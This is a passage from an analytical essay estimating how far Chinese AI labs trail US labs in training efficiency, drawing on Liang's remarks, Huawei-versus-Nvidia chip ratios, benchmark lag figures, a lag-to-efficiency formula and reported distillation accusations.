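The old gap may not have closed. Most of what Liang said about cost concerned running models for customers. DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of new hardware in ten months, and he thought no other company could match that. The 2024 estimate was about training, and a model that took a lot of compute to train can still be cheap to run. Liang gave no figure for training efficiency relative to American labs.

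The closest he came was a garbled passage about size. He expected DeepSeek, with 50 billion active parameters, to roughly match "this wave of open source" in speed and quality but fall well behind "its" large unreleased model. "Its" seems to refer to a single company, so the transcription software may have misheard the name of a model, perhaps Anthropic's Opus, as "open source". If so, Liang believed DeepSeek could match a leading American model already on sale, and would fall short of the unreleased one mainly because it was smaller. He hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters by the end of 2026.

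He was less sure about larger models. He said DeepSeek still had many experiments to run with tens of billions of active parameters, and that a Chinese lab that forced through a much larger run would have to skip research that should come first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of some methods grows with scale. Chinese labs could therefore be as efficient as American ones at the sizes they can train now, but less efficient at larger sizes.

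### Labelled data

The other doubling in 2024 was for data, where Liang still saw a gap, now specifically in high-quality labelling. In this work, skilled people write, correct or grade the examples that a model learns from. OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, with more money and more chips. Chinese labs had begun only about six months before the meeting, around the end of 2025. He presumably meant large-scale labelling, since the specialists who met in January 2025 had already heard that he labelled data himself.

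Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were now doing this work. Liang said expert labelling costs as much in China as in America, so DeepSeek was starting with the cheaper kinds. He expected Chinese labs to be fairly good at it within a year.

This is mostly a different gap from the one he described in 2024, which a lab could make up for with twice the data and twice the compute. In 2026 he was talking about examples that Chinese labs did not yet have.

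He was also answering a question about post-training, the stages that follow a model's first training on general text. R1 needed little labelling in post-training because a program could check its answers. Many other tasks have no automatic check, and twice as much web text would not teach a model to do them. The labelling gap therefore has no obvious multiplier comparable to the factor of two from 2024.

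The two gaps overlap. A model learns more per token from well-chosen data, so an outsider who sees only the compute and the result can't tell whether the data or the learning was poor. Liang may have had both in mind when he spoke of data efficiency in 2024. He did not mention the earlier factor of two to the investors, so the transcript doesn't show whether it had shrunk.

Labelling is also the clearest exception to his claim that compute explains everything. He first said that DeepSeek could not afford to label data as the Americans did. But when another investor asked whether the new money would help, he replied that the bottleneck was time, not money or chips.

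### Four Huawei chips to one from Nvidia

Liang also used a factor of four to compare Chinese and Nvidia chips. He said that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips could do the work of one Nvidia GB300, and that Huawei was two years behind. He summed up the gap as 四倍加两年, "four times plus two years". He counted the two years from the GB200, the GB300's predecessor.

The Huawei ratio is about how many chips it takes to do a given amount of calculation, so it bears on the compute shortage. It is separate from the fourfold efficiency gap of 2024, which would be the same whoever made the chips. A lab that had a fourfold efficiency gap and also had to use Huawei chips would need sixteen times as many chips as a leading lab that used Nvidia's, because the two ratios multiply.

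Cunningham tested the ratio against the chips' specifications and a model of whole-system performance, and found that it depends on the workload. The right-hand column below applies each range to the 16,000 chips that Huawei had allotted to DeepSeek, which Liang equated to 4,000 Nvidia chips.

| Basis of comparison | Huawei chips per GB300 | GB300s that 16,000 Huawei chips replace |
|---|---|---|
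| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 | about 8,000 |
| Raw calculation and running models | about 3 to 5 | about 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Training frontier models | about 8 to 10 | about 1,600 to 2,000 |

When a model answers users, its chips spend much of their time moving data through memory, which is where Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's. Training depends more on raw calculation. It also requires the whole cluster to exchange updates constantly, so slow connections and failed machines delay the whole job. Cunningham considers four to one a reasonable planning figure for running models but far too favourable to Huawei for frontier training. The training range is an estimate, since the version of the 950 in the comparison was not due until late 2026.

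Liang had also applied the ratio to training, saying that a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei chips. At eight to ten Huawei chips per GB300, training it in the same time would take 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips. Liang did not expect to train such a model on Huawei hardware in 2026. He said DeepSeek was buying the 950s mainly to help Huawei improve its software, and that 16,000 were enough to train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next.

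Counting chips instead of compute is misleading, as a model from the delivery company Meituan shows. Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, probably of an older type than the 950. Cunningham estimates that the run used 1.0×10^25 FLOP and 1.7 million chip-days, or about 41 million chip-hours. That is three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but about fifteen times the chip-hours. Each of Meituan's chips therefore did about a fifth as much calculation per hour as DeepSeek's, a gap that would remain even if Meituan's training methods were as efficient as DeepSeek's.

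## To December 2026: what outside measurements can show

Outsiders can't measure the efficiency gap directly, because the leading US labs don't publish how much compute they use for training. In its table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI marks the compute of most American models as unknown and its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. Chinese developers often publish model sizes and token counts, so their compute is easier to estimate. Outsiders instead measure the lag, the time from when a result first appears at a leading US lab to when a Chinese lab matches it. Converting a lag into an efficiency gap takes further assumptions, and the estimate depends largely on them.

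### The lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Through 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Liang gave his fourfold estimate two months later.

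Epoch AI later measured the lag for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and, leniently, counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

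The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release in April 2026 and judged it eight months behind the leading US models, about level with GPT-5. V4 scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics. It did much worse on two tests whose questions are not public, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% to 78% on rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI belongs to one side of the US-Chinese rivalry, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, a science benchmark.

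DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier in reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The same disagreement arose after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's lag on both indexes and preferred the ECI, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a third index, also from Artificial Analysis, that keeps scores comparable over time.

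| Model | Source and measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, partly non-public tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *DeepSeek-V4*, reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka, Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, Progress Index | 2.1 |

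The figure for K3.1 Pro is the lag on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, and the lag on that date was 52 days.

Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, nearly twice K3.1 Pro's lag. The lag therefore measures the distance from two or three companies, and most other American developers are behind them too.

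Lag can also change a lot while efficiency barely changes. yaroslavvb estimates that DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind at its release in December 2024. R1 came out four weeks later, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind, a little over four months. The two figures come from different indexes, but most of the drop is probably real, because DeepSeek had added reasoning to the same base model. This added about 5% to V3's training cost.

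### How much compute the Chinese models used

The formula C = 6ND, counting only active parameters, gives rough estimates of training compute for the main Chinese models of 2026. Cunningham made the estimates for LongCat 2.0 and Kimi K3.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 FLOP |
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0×10^25 FLOP |
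| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 104 billion | unknown, assumed to be 35 trillion | 2.4×10^25 FLOP |

The K3 figure is the weakest of the three. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham used LongCat's token count. With that count, the formula gives 2.2×10^25, slightly less than the published estimate. With 50 trillion tokens, it would give 3.1×10^25. The formula also omits the compute used for attention and for routing tokens to experts. None of the three figures includes post-training or experiments.

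Chinese training runs have grown quickly. V4 Pro came sixteen months after V3 and took three times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, took 3.0×10^24 FLOP, so K3, a year later, took about eight times as much. Moonshot may have reduced its lag largely by using more compute.

### From a lag to an efficiency gap

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that the largest current US training run uses F units of compute, that frontier runs grow h times a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result g times a year. A Chinese lab has a lag of L years, so it has just matched a result that a US lab reached with F/h^L. With today's methods the US lab could repeat that result for F/(gh)^L. If the Chinese lab used F/R, the efficiency gap G is

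G = (F/R) / (F/(gh)^L) = (gh)^L / R

This extends the date correction from the discussion of V3 to allow for the growth of US runs. If Liang's remark about a twentieth of America's compute applies to a single run, R = 20. With g = h = 4, a one-year lag gives a gap of 16/20, or 0.8, so the Chinese lab needs slightly less compute than the American one. A seven-month lag gives 0.25, a fourfold Chinese lead, and a two-year lag gives 12.8, a large Chinese deficit. Liang mentioned lags from six months to two years in a single answer, so his remark is compatible with either a lead or a deficit.

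The break-even point is a lag of 13 months, and a fourfold gap would take 19. Every additional three months doubles the result.

Current estimates of g and h are too uncertain to narrow this down. For h, Epoch AI's figures give growth of 3.9 times a year, from 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5×10^26 for Grok 4 in July 2025. But GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, took an estimated 6.6×10^25. Measured from GPT-4 to GPT-5, growth was only 1.6 times a year.

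The same table provides a check on g. In March 2025 Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 scored higher than GPT-4 had two years earlier, with a ninth of the compute, so g was at least 3. Gemma 3 also roughly equalled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nine months older and had used an estimated twelve times as much compute. This comparison implies a g of about 30, though the compute figure for Sonnet is speculative. Ho and colleagues estimate g at 2.8, and Epoch AI's best guess is 10.

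| Assumed g and h (R = 20) | Gap at 7 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2.8, h = 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| g = 4, h = 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| g = 10, h = 4 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 80 |

A lag of seven months gives a gap below 1 in every row. The result also depends on R. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese labs as having about a tenth of the compute of the leading US ones, which would make R = 10 and double every number in the table. If the largest US run is still the size of Grok 4's, K3 used about a twentieth as much compute and V4 Pro only a fiftieth, but newer US runs are probably larger.

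A comparison of two particular models avoids both h and R. CAISI found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimate GPT-5 took 6.8 times as much compute as the formula gives for V4 Pro, so

G = g^0.71 / 6.8

This gives 0.4 for g = 4, 0.8 for g = 10 and 2.4 for g = 50. A fourfold gap would require methods to improve a hundredfold a year. DeepSeek therefore seems to have needed no more compute than OpenAI to reach this level of performance, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is several times too high.

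Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can be compared without correcting for date either, because these open-weight reasoning models came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they used almost the same compute, 4.8×10^24 FLOP for Qwen3 and 4.9×10^24 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3 scored 145 on the ECI and gpt-oss-120b scored 140. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between V3 and Llama, since OpenAI may well have kept its best methods for the models it sells.

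Differences between American labs are just as large. Grok 4 used more than seven times the estimated compute of GPT-5 and scored lower, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. A Chinese lab could therefore use compute much more efficiently than one American company and much less efficiently than another.

### Distillation

All of these calculations credit a Chinese lab with everything its model can do, including what the model learned from American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers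 and to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic said it had used network addresses and other technical data to trace the accounts, in some cases to individual researchers. It concluded that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and did not show that export controls had failed. As with Amodei's essay, the company had an interest in the outcome, and the data behind its accusation are not public.

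Two days later, *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, a commentary on the investors' site iTiger, noted that Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally replied. It argued that American labs had themselves trained on unlicensed data and were protecting their own interests.

The dispute returned in July, when the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the charge and said its progress was independent (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence.

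A White House official accused Moonshot's Kimi of copying Anthropic. Randy Xia of Moonshot joked in reply that the company must have set a world record, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But scaling01 dates Fable 5 to 37 days before K3, and Raschka's figures also put it on 9 June. Five weeks is very little time to develop a model of K3's size from scratch, though it could be enough to use Fable's outputs in post-training.

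Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a lab several times more efficient, but calls the evidence patchy. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. Distillation requires little text. DeepSeek's researchers used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, Moonshot would have collected 34 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.5 billion.

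If distillation cut V4's compute needs by a factor of three, DeepSeek's gap without it would be three times as large. The estimate would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, roughly equal to the American lab. The alleged 150,000 exchanges seem too few to have saved that much compute across all of V4's abilities, but DeepSeek may have collected more, and a good grader's responses can be more useful than their length suggests.

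### Benchmarks, unreleased models and experiments

Labs can also shorten their measured lag by training for widely used tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI warns that its own figure probably understates the lag for this reason. With g = h = 4 and R = 20, increasing the lag from five months to nine raises the efficiency gap from 0.16 to 0.4.

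Unreleased American models have a similar effect, because a lag measured from public releases starts too late. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027. They may have caught up sooner, since by early November K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. Chinese labs may also hold back models, but they have less spare compute to train models they don't sell.

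The last problem is that the formula compares final training runs, while figures such as a tenth or a twentieth may refer to all of a lab's compute. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. Suppose a US lab puts a tenth of its compute into the final run, and a Chinese lab with a twentieth of the US lab's compute puts in a third of its own. Their final runs then differ by a factor of six instead of 20, and the efficiency gap at a lag of seven months is 0.84 instead of 0.25.
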